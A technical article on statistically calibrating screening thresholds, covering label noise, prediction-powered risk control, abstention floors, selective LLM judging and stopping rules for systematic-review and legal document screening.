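When labellers mark negatives as positives, the threshold usually ends up lower than it needs to be. Suppose they label 10,000 texts, of which 200 are positives, and wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 negatives as positive. That adds 98 texts, so a third of the 298 labelled positives are really negatives, and most of these score low. With a 5% target for false exclusions, only about 14 of the 298 can fall below the threshold. If the 98 are typical negatives, the screener can discard at most about 14% of all negatives.

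A second reader can fix this with little work, but should recheck all 298 labelled positives. Correcting only the low scorers would leave negatives mislabelled as positives among the high scorers, making the screener's misses seem rarer than they are.

When labellers overlook hard positives, the bound becomes too optimistic, as in the keyword example. Suppose labellers overlook 34% of positives, as the first-pass reviewers did in the Redgrave data. If a screener excludes 5% of the positives they recognise and 20% of those they overlook, its real false-exclusion rate is 0.66 × 5% + 0.34 × 20% = 10.1%. Missed positives unrelated to the screener's scores would only reduce the number of calibration positives.

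#### Correcting for random errors

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) adapts the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm to noisy labels. It assumes that labelling errors are random within each class, so labellers are no more likely to overlook a hard positive than an easy one. Under this assumption, ignoring the errors leaves the guarantee valid but more conservative than necessary.

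Let m₀ be the share of labelled positives that really are positives, and m₁ the share of labelled negatives that are really positives. The false-exclusion rate measured on the labelled positives at threshold t is then too high by

(1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁) × (share of labelled negatives below t − share of labelled positives below t).

Suppose that m₀ = 95%, m₁ = 5%, and 60% of labelled negatives and 8% of labelled positives score below t. The correction is then 2.9 percentage points, so the real false-exclusion rate is about 5.1%. The algorithm estimates this correction and subtracts it from the usual upper bound, which allows a higher threshold.

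Yao and colleagues tested both versions on 4,601 emails with deliberately corrupted labels, repeating the experiment 1,000 times for each of four classifiers. Genuine email was the protected class, and α and δ were both 10%. With the standard algorithm, the error rate on genuine email exceeded α in at most 0.4% of runs. With the adjusted one, it did so in 8.0 to 9.6% of runs, close to the 10% allowed. The adjusted algorithm also missed less spam, for example 12.0% with a random forest classifier, compared with 15.2% for the standard algorithm.

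The algorithm is reliable only if the user does not overestimate the label noise. In a simulation with 5% noise in each class, assuming 7% made the algorithm miss its target in 46% of runs at the largest sample size. Even unbiased noise estimates failed, because they are sometimes too high. If labellers mostly overlook hard positives, the algorithm may raise a threshold that was already too high.

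#### Conformal methods with noisy labels

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, are more optimistic about calibrating on noisy labels. They worked with *prediction sets*, lists of plausible labels that should include the true one at a chosen rate. They used images that about 50 people had labelled and calibrated with one person's labels, which disagreed with the majority about 5% of the time. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

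Their simulations included an exception, in which coverage fell when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one. This matters for screeners because overlooked positives are the same kind of error. Their coverage figure also averages over all classes, which can hide errors on a rare one.

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) analyses each class separately, as a screener requires, and concludes that a practical correction needs assumptions about the labelling errors. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to use noisy labels to recover the threshold that error-free labels would give when the noise level is known, but it too assumes that errors don't depend on the text given the true label.

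### Labels written by a model

A stronger language model could label the calibration set in place of human annotators. The bound would then apply only to the texts that this model labels positive, and would exclude any positives it missed. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) accepts only some of a model's labels and bounds the share of accepted labels that are wrong. When positives are rare, this share has the same weakness as accuracy, because a model could miss most positives and still have few wrong labels.

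*Prediction-powered* risk control combines many model-written labels with a small human sample. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the error rate as the sum of two averages:

1. the average loss on a large set of texts without human labels, using the model's labels;
2. the average difference between the loss with the human label and the loss with the model's label, on the human-labelled texts.

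The second average corrects the bias in the first, so the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the model's labels are. Pooling the two kinds of label does not correct this bias, and in their image experiment it failed to meet the target.

With enough unlabelled texts, the variance of the estimate depends almost entirely on how much the two losses differ. The method needs fewer human labels if these differences vary less than the human-labelled losses do.

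Applying this to the false-exclusion rate takes an extra step, because nobody knows which unlabelled texts are positives. One solution is to give every negative a loss of 0, every excluded positive a loss of 1 − α, and every kept positive a loss of −α. The average loss is then at most 0 exactly when the false-exclusion rate is at most α.

This loss also shows how accurate the model's labels need to be. At 2% prevalence and a 5% target, excluded positives make up about 1 in 1,000 texts. The method saves labels only if the model's mistakes on excluded texts are rarer than that:

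| Model's mistakes on excluded texts, as a share of all texts | Human labels needed for the same variance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | about a fifth as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | about the same |
| 1 in 100 | about ten times as many |

The labelling model also has to catch positives that the screener misses. If the screener itself labelled every text it excluded as negative, people would still have to find all its misses.

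Einbinder, Ringel and Romano give two finite-sample versions. One uses exact Clopper–Pearson bounds for 0/1 losses and works better with few human labels. The other uses a betting bound and works better with a few thousand. They tested whether a language model could stop reading film reviews early without losing much accuracy. With 300 human labels and 50,000 from a model that was about 93% accurate, at most points in the text the exact version stopped earlier than human labels alone allowed. A large-sample version was riskier. In the image experiment, with 130 human labels, it missed its target in 18% of runs, above the permitted 10%. These tasks had looser targets of 10% and 15% and didn't involve rare positives, so the savings may not carry over to screening.

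Choosing which texts people label could help further. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combined choosing which examples to label with model predictions, and reached the intended confidence level with substantially fewer labels on regression and image tasks. For a screener, the most useful texts to label would often be excluded ones that the stronger model might have got wrong, because a mistake on an excluded text adds far more variance than one on a text the screener keeps.

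## How much can still be excluded under the bound

A screener that excludes nothing has a false-exclusion rate of zero and so meets every target, but people still have to read every text. A screener's value depends on the share of negatives it excludes at its certified threshold.

### The same bound with different workloads

Suppose two scorers screen the same 10,000 texts, of which 200 are positive and 9,800 are negative, and each scorer's certified threshold excludes 5% of the positives. The strong scorer's threshold also excludes 80% of the negatives, while the weak scorer's excludes 20%.

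| | Strong scorer | Weak scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Positives excluded | 10 | 10 |
| Negatives excluded | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Texts left to read | 2,150 | 8,030 |
| Texts read per positive found | 11 | 42 |

At one minute per text, the reading takes about 36 hours with the strong scorer and 134 hours with the weak one. In the software-engineering review from the first section, GPT-4o came close to the strong scorer, excluding 81% of the irrelevant articles and 5.8% of the relevant ones. Users can measure the workload without labels by counting how many texts score below the threshold.

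The high-probability rule needs a wider safety margin when the calibration set has few positives, which also reduces how much can be excluded. The next table shows this effect at a 5% target with δ = 5%. It assumes that the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 for the strong scorer and 0.71 for the weak one.

| Calibration positives | Average false-exclusion rate | Negatives excluded, strong scorer | Negatives excluded, weak scorer |
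|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.7% | 64% | 9% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 67% | 10% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 70% | 12% |
| 500 | 3.4% | 75% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 77% | 17% |

Increasing the number of calibration positives from 59 to 1,000 reduces the amount of reading by about a third with the strong scorer, but by only 8% with the weak one. A team with a weak scorer would do better to work on the prompt or the model than to collect more positives.

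Bedi and colleagues measured how much the scorer matters for their medical-summary tool. They calibrated several scorers to the same 15% target and counted the summary sentences that each one flagged for a clinician to check:

| Scorer | Summaries of doctor–patient conversations | Summaries of hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| DeBERTa, a small model trained to compare statements | 48.3% | 61.2% |
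| AlignScore, a factual-consistency scorer | 66.3% | 58.7% |
| BERT text similarity | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3.5-4B flagged every sentence, so it saved no work. Presumably it gave too many unsupported sentences the highest score, so only a threshold at the top of the scale could catch them. GPT-5 mini's lead may be partly an artefact, because GPT-5 wrote the calibration labels and the two models may make similar mistakes.

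Adding a second filter after calibration to cut the workload can break the bound. Bedi and colleagues tried this on a related task, which was to find important source sentences that a summary had left out. They calibrated a threshold on importance, then dropped any sentence that the summary already seemed to cover. The share of omissions missed rose to between 19 and 50%, above the 15% target on all five datasets. Calibrating the two thresholds together kept the error below the target. On the doctor–patient conversations, it also reduced the share of source sentences that clinicians had to check to 29%, compared with 57% when the tool used importance alone.

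### The trap in limiting the error among exclusions

A limit on the error rate among excluded texts has the opposite problem, because a screener can meet it by excluding everything. If 2% of texts are positive, excluding every text gives an error rate of 2%, which is within a 5% limit. A procedure that chooses the threshold with the smallest workload under this limit would therefore exclude every text.

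A somewhat stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. The two error rates are related by

false-exclusion rate = error among exclusions × share of texts excluded / prevalence.

If the limit on the share of positives among excluded texts is 0.5% and the screener excludes 7,850 of the 10,000 texts, it can lose 39 positives, or almost 20% of all positives. To keep the false-exclusion rate at or below 5% however many texts the screener excludes, the limit has to be 5% of the 2% prevalence, or 0.1%. Certifying this limit with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 labelled exclusions, none of them positive. Finding 59 positives by random sampling takes about as many labels, and the team also needs to know the prevalence to set the 0.1% limit.

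### The abstention floor

Many methods for language models bound a similar quantity, the error rate among accepted answers. The model answers some cases and defers the rest, usually to a person. If its error rate across all cases is above the target, it can meet the target only by deferring at least a certain share of them.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Varun Kotte calls this minimum the abstention floor. Let μ be the model's error rate if it answered everything, and suppose μ is above the target α. Then any rule that meets the target must defer at least

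(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let p be the share of cases the model answers. Errors among these answers make up at most αp of all cases, because the rule meets the target.
2. Errors among the deferred cases make up at most 1 − p of all cases, even if every deferred answer would have been wrong.
3. Together these give μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

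For example, Qwen2.5-72B had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news articles. Meeting a 10% target would require deferring at least 15.6% of cases. With 1,000 cases and 240 errors, deferring 156 of the errors leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, just under 10%.

This example assumes a perfect score that defers only wrong answers. Real scores also defer some correct answers, so more cases go to people. If the score is uninformative, the accepted answers have the same error rate as the rest, and the model has to defer everything. When losses can be partial, even a perfect ranking may not reach the floor. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 25%, the floor is one-third, but the model has to defer half of the cases.

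A bound on the false-exclusion rate has no such floor. Keeping a text is never a false exclusion, so a team can always meet the target by lowering the threshold, and a bad screener only leaves the team with more texts to read. The floor also doesn't prevent the problem described in the previous section. At 2% prevalence, a screener that excludes everything has μ = 2%, which is below a 5% target, so it doesn't have to defer anything.

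### Kotte's benchmark

Kotte tested how often a bound on the error among accepted answers could be certified in practice. The benchmark covers six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and eight datasets: three for finding names in text, two for answering factual questions, two for multiple-choice questions and one for extracting data into JSON, a structured format. With up to five confidence scores per dataset, this made 179 combinations. Kotte tested each at error targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20%, giving 716 configurations, with δ = 10% and 60% of the data used for calibration.

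The error rates below are averages over the five smaller models. The last three columns show how many configurations each bound from the section on certifying prompts could certify.

| Task | Average error | Floor at a 10% target | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Finding names | 46% | 40% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
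| Factual questions | 62% | 58% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 36% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Nearly all the certificates were for JSON extraction, where the models rarely made errors. On the other three tasks, even the betting bound certified only 8 of 628 configurations.

The abstention floor, which is Kotte's explanation, can't fully account for this. A model with a 46% error rate could answer up to 60% of cases at a 10% target if its score ranked errors well enough. Most of the scores ranked them poorly, and the search procedure probably made matters worse. It started with the highest-scoring answers, possibly as few as 20, and stopped at the first failed test. Twenty answers are too few to pass any of the three tests, even at a 20% target with no errors. Some configurations may therefore have failed before the search reached a set large enough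 to certify.

A tighter bound also helped. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Kotte ran as an extra check, certified 94 configurations.

None of the certificates in the table broke its target on the test data. Over five random splits, violations occurred in 1 of 261 certificates for Hoeffding's bound, 1 of 361 for Bernstein's and 1 of 409 for the betting bound, all three from the same configuration. Hoeffding–Bentkus had 6 violations in 479 certificates. All four rates are far below the 10% that δ allows.

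Self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer, was the best score on seven of the eight datasets, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82. Token margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, was best for JSON extraction, with an AUROC of 0.82, but was close to chance on most other datasets. Combining several scores raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and didn't certify any configuration that a single score had failed to certify. The benchmark didn't include verbal confidence.

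Current models would probably do better on these tasks, since a lower error rate lowers the floor. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average error fell from 49% at 3 billion parameters to 36% at 14 billion.

### Sending uncertain texts to a person

A screener can also send a text to a person instead of excluding or keeping it. In a systematic review, people usually read every record that the screener keeps, so this option adds little. It matters more when keeping or flagging a text has an immediate drawback, such as when a safety monitor blocks a user's message.

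A three-way rule needs two thresholds. The lower one comes from the calibration positives and limits false exclusions, as before. The upper one comes from the calibration negatives and limits the share of negatives that the screener flags automatically. A person decides the cases in between. Using δ/2 for each threshold keeps the chance that either limit fails at or below δ.

Suppose a monitor uses the strong scorer's lower threshold and an upper threshold that flags 1% of negatives, and 120 of the 200 positives score above the upper one:

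| | Passed automatically | Sent to a person | Blocked automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 10 | 70 | 120 | 200 |
| Negatives | 7,840 | 1,862 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Total | 7,850 | 1,932 | 218 | 10,000 |

The person reads 1,932 texts instead of 2,150, only 10% fewer, and the monitor blocks 98 harmless messages without anyone checking them. Those are 45% of everything it blocks. When positives are rare, automatic blocking saves little work, so it mainly makes sense when a delay would be harmful.

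Some reviewers let the model express doubt in words. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review on software testing, a model labelled each record "include", "maybe" or "exclude" and kept anything it could not confidently exclude. Two authors then checked all the kept records and a sample of the exclusions, without seeing the model's labels. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-exclusion rate, because nobody calibrated how confident the model had to be to exclude a record.

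Disagreement between runs can also identify doubtful cases. Figalová and colleagues suggest that teams with few reviewers could have people check only uncertain records or those on which screeners disagree. In their study, checking disagreements between the two GPT-5.4 runs would have caught the 29 eligible studies that only one run kept, but none that both excluded.

#### Selective judging

Selective judging applies the same idea to language models that evaluate other models' answers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had models decide which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is below a calibrated threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains. The confidence score comes from prompting the model with examples of different people's preferences and averaging its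 answers.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement and δ = 10%, the three-model system judged 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the system's verdicts. A simpler method used GPT-4 alone, with the threshold that just met the target on the calibration data. It judged 60.9% of cases but met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

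In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show how far selective judging can be from the abstention floor. They ask a judge to compare two responses in both orders, then average its two probabilities and accept the verdict only if the average is far enough from 50%. The table gives their results at a 10% target on two sets of human-labelled comparisons, alongside the floor calculated from each judge's error rate.

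| Judge | MT-Bench: error | MT-Bench: floor | MT-Bench: deferred | RewardBench: error | RewardBench: floor | RewardBench: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% | 18.0% | 75.4% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4% | 14.9% | 49.6% | 12.6% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.6% | 12.9% | 49.8% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.8% | 45.7% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

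On MT-Bench, the judges deferred three to four times as many comparisons as the floor requires because their scores ranked errors imperfectly. Verbal confidence would have been much worse, since its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 for every judge and dataset, no better than chance.

The error among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7 to 9.9%, just under the target. These results may be better evidence than the paper's theorem, because the theorem's loss can rise or fall as the threshold increases. The standard proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover such losses.

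Applying these methods directly to screening would be misleading, because a model that always answers "exclude" is rarely wrong when positives are rare, even though it misses every positive. The threshold for exclusions still has to be set using the positives.

Deferred cases can be retried with new evidence before going to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had a language model judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. When a verdict was too uncertain, the model searched the web and judged again, with a second threshold for accepting the new verdict. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% target, this raised the share of cases judged from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Asking the judge to reconsider without new evidence reached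 only 7%.

The guarantee doesn't cover these higher figures, because the method chose the best of all threshold pairs on the calibration data without correcting for the search. With a Bonferroni correction, the share fell from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The average error was below the target with and without the correction. Badshah and colleagues argue that a valid method could reach a share much closer to the uncorrected figures, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases and Bonferroni ignores this overlap. Testing the pairs in an order fixed in advance could recover some of the difference while keeping the guarantee.

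## Results on document screening

Review teams and law firms usually screen a fixed collection and want to know the recall on those documents. The basic bound instead limits the false-exclusion rate over future documents from the same source, so a screener can meet the bound and still exclude too many relevant documents from one collection.

### Recall on a fixed collection

Suppose a screener's true false-exclusion rate is 4%, within its 5% target, and a new collection contains 200 positives. The screener will lose eight of them on average, but the actual number follows Bin(200, 0.04). There is therefore an 18% chance that it loses more than 10 and recall falls below 95%, even though the certificate is correct. To reduce that chance to 5%, the true rate would have to be about 3%.

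This problem arises when the calibration positives come from outside the collection being screened, such as from an earlier batch. A team that labels a random part of the collection can bound recall on that collection. If the collection has 200 positives, 95% recall allows 10 misses. When the threshold is the lowest score among the labelled positives, recall can fall below 95% only if the random sample contains none of the 11 lowest-scoring positives. If the sample contains 47 of the 200 positives, the chance of this is 4.8%.

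The next table gives the same calculation for other collections, with a 95% recall target and δ = 5%. The last column is the share of documents a team would have to label at random, on average, to find that many positives.

| Positives in the collection | Misses allowed | Random positives needed | Share of documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 80% |
| 50 | 2 | 31 | 62% |
| 200 | 10 | 47 | 24% |
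| 1,000 | 50 | 56 | 6% |

These figures are best cases because they apply only if the team knows the total number of positives in advance. If it doesn't, the binomial rule requires 59 positives. Many medical reviews have fewer than 50 eligible studies, so a team that wants this guarantee has to read most of the records before the screener can exclude any.

One way around this is to count every abstract worth reading in full as positive, since there are usually several times as many of these as eligible studies. The guarantee then applies to that larger group as a whole, and the false-exclusion rate among the eligible studies could be lower or higher.

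### Stopping rules for ranked documents

In technology-assisted review, people read documents in order of predicted relevance, and a classifier updates the order as they go. Stopping has the same effect as setting a threshold, because it excludes everything still unread.

Many teams use rules of thumb to decide when to stop screening. *When to stop reviewing* describes one for ASReview, a popular open-source screening tool. Suppose a team has 10,000 records and finds five relevant ones in a random sample of 100. The team assumes that 5% of all the records are relevant and stops after finding 500. But five in 100 is compatible with a total of about 160 to 1,130 relevant records.

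Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how often this rule fails even with a much larger sample. For a collection of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with a random sample of 1,000 and a 95% recall target, the rule stops too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, it overestimates the number of relevant documents so much that the team never finds enough to stop and reads everything. It saves work and meets the target in only 23% of cases.

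Published reviews often don't report their stopping criterion. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews that had excluded records automatically, and 57 of them gave none.

#### Quantile rules

A better method is to draw a random sample before the review starts, have an expert label it, and track how many of its positives the reviewers have found. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that for a target of 80% recall, stopping once reviewers have found 80% of the sample's positives is biased. This rule checks the estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it is high enough, which is often when recall happens to be higher on the sample than on the whole collection. With 50 positives in the sample, the rule stops when reviewers find the 40th, and recall on the whole collection is then below 80% about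 58% of the time.

Their solution is to fix the stopping point in advance as a position among the sample's positives. The *Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound* (QBCB) rule stops when reviewers find the j-th of r positives, where j is the smallest number for which

P(Bin(r, t) ≤ j − 1) ≥ 1 − δ

and t is the recall target. This is the high-probability threshold rule counted from the other end. Stopping at the 45th of 50 positives is the same as setting the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. Lewis and colleagues also prove that the binomial formula is safe for a fixed collection whenever the recall target is above 50%, so the team doesn't need to know the total number of positives.

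The table compares the two rules for 80% recall, with δ = 5% for QBCB.

| Positives in the random sample | Biased rule stops at | QBCB stops at | Share of the sample found at the QBCB stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 18 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 24 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 40 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 127 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 366 | 380 | 83% |

The rule works for any reading order, whether a language model or a classifier ranks the documents, as long as the sample does not influence that order.

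With few positives in the sample, the review has to run well past its target. Lewis and colleagues measured the extra work on about 161,000 documents from a standard text-classification collection, drawing 100 random samples of each size for nine topics. For one common but difficult topic, reviewers had to read 94% of the collection with the worst sample of 14 positives. For another topic, the worst sample of 14 positives led to 14 times as much work as the worst sample of 30. A small sample minimized the total work only for a very rare, easy topic, where finding each positive by random sampling meant labelling about 410 negatives and the classifier found the relevant documents quickly anyway.

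Overshooting the target can also be unwelcome in itself. Lewis and colleagues point out that a litigant who must hand over 80% of the responsive documents gains nothing by handing over 90%.

#### Whether recall is the right target

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, question the target. They looked at reviews of diagnostic tests, where a reader may only want to know whether a test is accurate enough, for example whether it detects more than 75% of cases. Their rule stops screening when the confidence interval for the test's accuracy no longer includes that cut-off.

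The rule was tested on 135 questions from published reviews. For questions about detection rates, it found only 42% of the relevant studies, yet it led to the same decision as the full evidence 93% of the time and left 74% of documents unread. For questions about false-positive rates, it found 31% of the relevant studies, led to the same decision 97% of the time and left 85% of documents unread. An established method aiming for 70% recall reached 98% recall and left 56 to 60% of documents unread.

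The new rule is a heuristic without a guarantee, and its 7% error rate on questions about detection rates may be too high for a clinical guideline. The rule also assumes that the studies found first are typical of the rest. Still, a bound on recall counts every missed study equally, even though missing a small study that agrees with 20 others clearly matters less than missing a large one that contradicts them.

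### Sampling the excluded pile

A team can also run its screener first and then check the excluded documents. Suppose the screener keeps 2,000 of 10,000 documents, and people read all 2,000 and find 190 positives. They then read a random 300 of the 8,000 excluded documents and find no positives.

Finding no misses in 300 draws is still consistent with many misses among the 8,000 documents. It rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, which is 80 documents, or 77 by the exact hypergeometric calculation. Recall could therefore be as low as 190 / (190 + 77) = 71%.

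| Excluded documents sampled, none positive | Misses still possible | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 77 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 90% |
| 1,910 | 10 | 95% |

Showing 95% recall requires sampling nearly a quarter of the excluded pile and finding no relevant documents. The earlier table gives the same fraction for a collection with 200 positives, because in both cases the sample has to be large enough to catch at least one of 11 hypothetical misses. If people are going to read the kept documents anyway, sampling only the excluded pile takes less work than sampling the whole collection. But only a sample drawn at the start can be used to set a threshold as well as test it.

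Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a version for cases where nobody reads all the kept documents, as when a law firm hands over whatever its tool selects. The team samples both the kept and the excluded documents, then calculates the guaranteed recall from a lower bound on the positives kept and an upper bound on the positives missed. If a sample of 300 from the 2,000 kept documents contained 29 positives, and the excluded sample again contained none, the guaranteed recall would fall from 71% to about 58%.

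#### The hypergeometric stopping test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen use this calculation to decide when to stop. Reviewers read in ranked order for a while, then switch to reading the remaining documents at random. The test asks how surprising the random sample would be if recall were still below the target:

1. Work out the smallest number of positives that could have remained at the switch if recall is below the target: K = ⌊(positives found in total) / (target recall) − (positives found before the switch) + 1⌋.
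2. Calculate the probability of finding as few positives as the sample did, or fewer, if K remained.
3. Stop if this probability is below 5%.

In the example, K = ⌊190 / 0.95 − 190 + 1⌋ = 11. After 300 documents with no positives, the probability is 66%, so the team has to keep reading. The probability drops below 5% after about 1,910 documents with no positives. If one of those 1,910 were positive, K would rise to 12 and the probability to 18%, and the team would have to read more.

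In simulations of six scenarios, with a million samples in total, the test stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. On real review datasets, it reduced reading by an average of 17%. This modest saving is consistent with the arithmetic above, since reviews with few relevant studies need large random samples.

Some legal teams repeat a simpler test. They sample the unread pile and stop if the sample contains no responsive documents. Otherwise they use the sample for further training, continue the review and test again. Lewis and colleagues warn that repeated testing has the same bias as the naive stopping rule, because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck.

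#### Two audits

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* used a language model to discard clearly irrelevant records and reports that one of 207 checked exclusions was a mistake, an error rate of 0.48% (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 2.66%). The 1,860 unchecked exclusions may therefore include about nine more mistakes, or as many as 50. Roughly half the records that went to full-text reading were eligible, so the review may have lost about four studies, or as many as 24. The paper argues that the missing studies are unlikely to change its main findings, which include a narrow majority of 42 out of 83, but it bases this on the estimate of four.

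*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a much higher error rate but a much better outcome. A second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded records and restored seven, or 5.7%. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the researchers estimate that about 21 eligible papers remain among the unchecked records. Because the review had kept 1,522 papers, they estimate recall at 98.6% (interval 97.5 to 99.8%). The high error rate had little effect on recall because there were few excluded records compared with the number of papers found.

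In the study by Figalová and colleagues, the four workflows that fed the review all left out the same 209 records, and nobody read those in full. A later run of GPT-5.4 picked out 13 of them, and on a second look two of the 13 deserved full-text reading. This shows that some records were wrongly left out, but it doesn't bound the number of mistakes among the other 196, because the model chose the 13. Bounding that number would require an audit of a random sample.

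### Thresholds tuned to a target recall

Hardly any published work applies conformal calibration directly to abstract screening or legal review with a language model. The closest 2026 paper, by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, offers theory and a numerical example but no trial on a real collection. The tests of language model screeners described below all lack a finite-sample guarantee. Some tuned a threshold to a target, and others only measured the recall of a fixed prompt.

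In *Zero-shot Generative Large Language Models for Systematic Review Screening Automation*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2024) set the threshold for each review using other reviews. Their models are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. They asked each model whether a study belonged in the review and used the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the score. For each review, they found the threshold that would have reached the target recall in each of the other reviews in the dataset, and used the median of those thresholds. The table shows results on 50 reviews of diagnostic tests. The ensemble combines two Llama 2 models with BioBERT, a small biomedical language model.

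| Screener | Threshold | Average recall | Reviews reaching 95% recall | Share of documents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | model's own yes or no | 87% | 26% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | tuned for 95% | 92% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | tuned for 100% | 99% | 96% | 20% |
| Ensemble | model's own yes or no | 13% | 0% | 98% |
| Ensemble | tuned for 95% | 93% | 52% | 50% |
| Ensemble | tuned for 100% | 97% | 90% | 29% |

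Only about half the reviews reached 95% recall, although the paper describes the tuned models as reliably meeting their recall targets. This was almost inevitable, because the threshold for each review was the median of the highest thresholds at which the other reviews still reached 95%. A new review's own highest threshold is as likely to be below that median as above it, and when it is below, the review misses the target.

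The basic conformal rule would fix this by treating each review as one example. With 49 earlier reviews, the team would sort their 49 thresholds and use the fifth-lowest instead of the median. If the new review is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its chance of falling short of 95% recall is at most 5/50, or 10%. The lower threshold would exclude fewer documents. Choosing it would also require no labels from the new review, which would suit reviews with few eligible studies. However, the exchangeability assumption is weak, because a review on a new subject may be unlike all the earlier ones. Godhwani and Benrimoh's tests with OLIVER, for example, gave very different recall on two reviews.

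Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold until the model kept all *seed studies*, which are relevant papers that researchers know about before they search. On a set of 39 reviews, this raised the share of reviews reaching 95% recall with Llama 2 7B from 54% to 77%, while the share of documents excluded fell from 40% to 22%. Seed studies come from the review itself, but they aren't a random sample of its positives, so this method can't support a bound either.

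*Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, presented by Abogunrin, Rey Sieiro and Lane at a health-economics conference in November 2025, calibrated and tested a GPT-4o screener on records from a single review. They used the model's token probabilities as scores, corrected them with isotonic regression on 20% of the labelled records, chose the threshold on another 20% and tested it on the remaining 60%. Recall on the test records was 83%, and 56% of the records the screener kept were relevant.

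Their conference abstract calls the threshold a "control knob" but doesn't give the target recall or the number of positives, so readers can't tell whether it worked. A threshold that just reaches the target on one part of the data will miss it on another part about half the time. If the 20% used for choosing the threshold held enough positives, the team could have obtained a guarantee just by picking a lower-ranked score.

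### Recall across prompts and reviews

Most studies set no explicit threshold. They prompt the model for a decision and report the recall, so the prompt itself acts as an uncalibrated threshold.

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much prompt wording matters. It tested 515 prompts with three open-weight models from 2024 on four medical reviews, using either titles or abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs. Average recall was 83.6%, and the models excluded fewer than 40% of the irrelevant papers. Recall averaged over models and reviews ranged from 35.6% for the worst prompt to 98.8% for the best.

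Shorter prompts with less information about the review tended to have higher recall, while prompts with detailed selection criteria balanced recall and precision better. With the most balanced prompts, the models had 72% recall and excluded 66% of irrelevant papers. Changing the prompt therefore trades recall against precision, as changing a threshold does, but less predictably.

None of these four reviews had enough included studies to certify a prompt for future studies at a 5% target. Each had at most 50, but certifying even one prompt takes 59, and choosing among all 515 prompts with a Bonferroni correction would take 181.

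Adam and colleagues also cite a test in which researchers optimised GPT-4 prompts separately for 10 reviews with 48,425 citations. Average recall on held-out abstracts was 97.7%, and the model excluded 85% of the ineligible ones. Fitting the prompt to each review with labelled examples seems to help a lot, but an average over 10 reviews doesn't bound the recall in any one of them.

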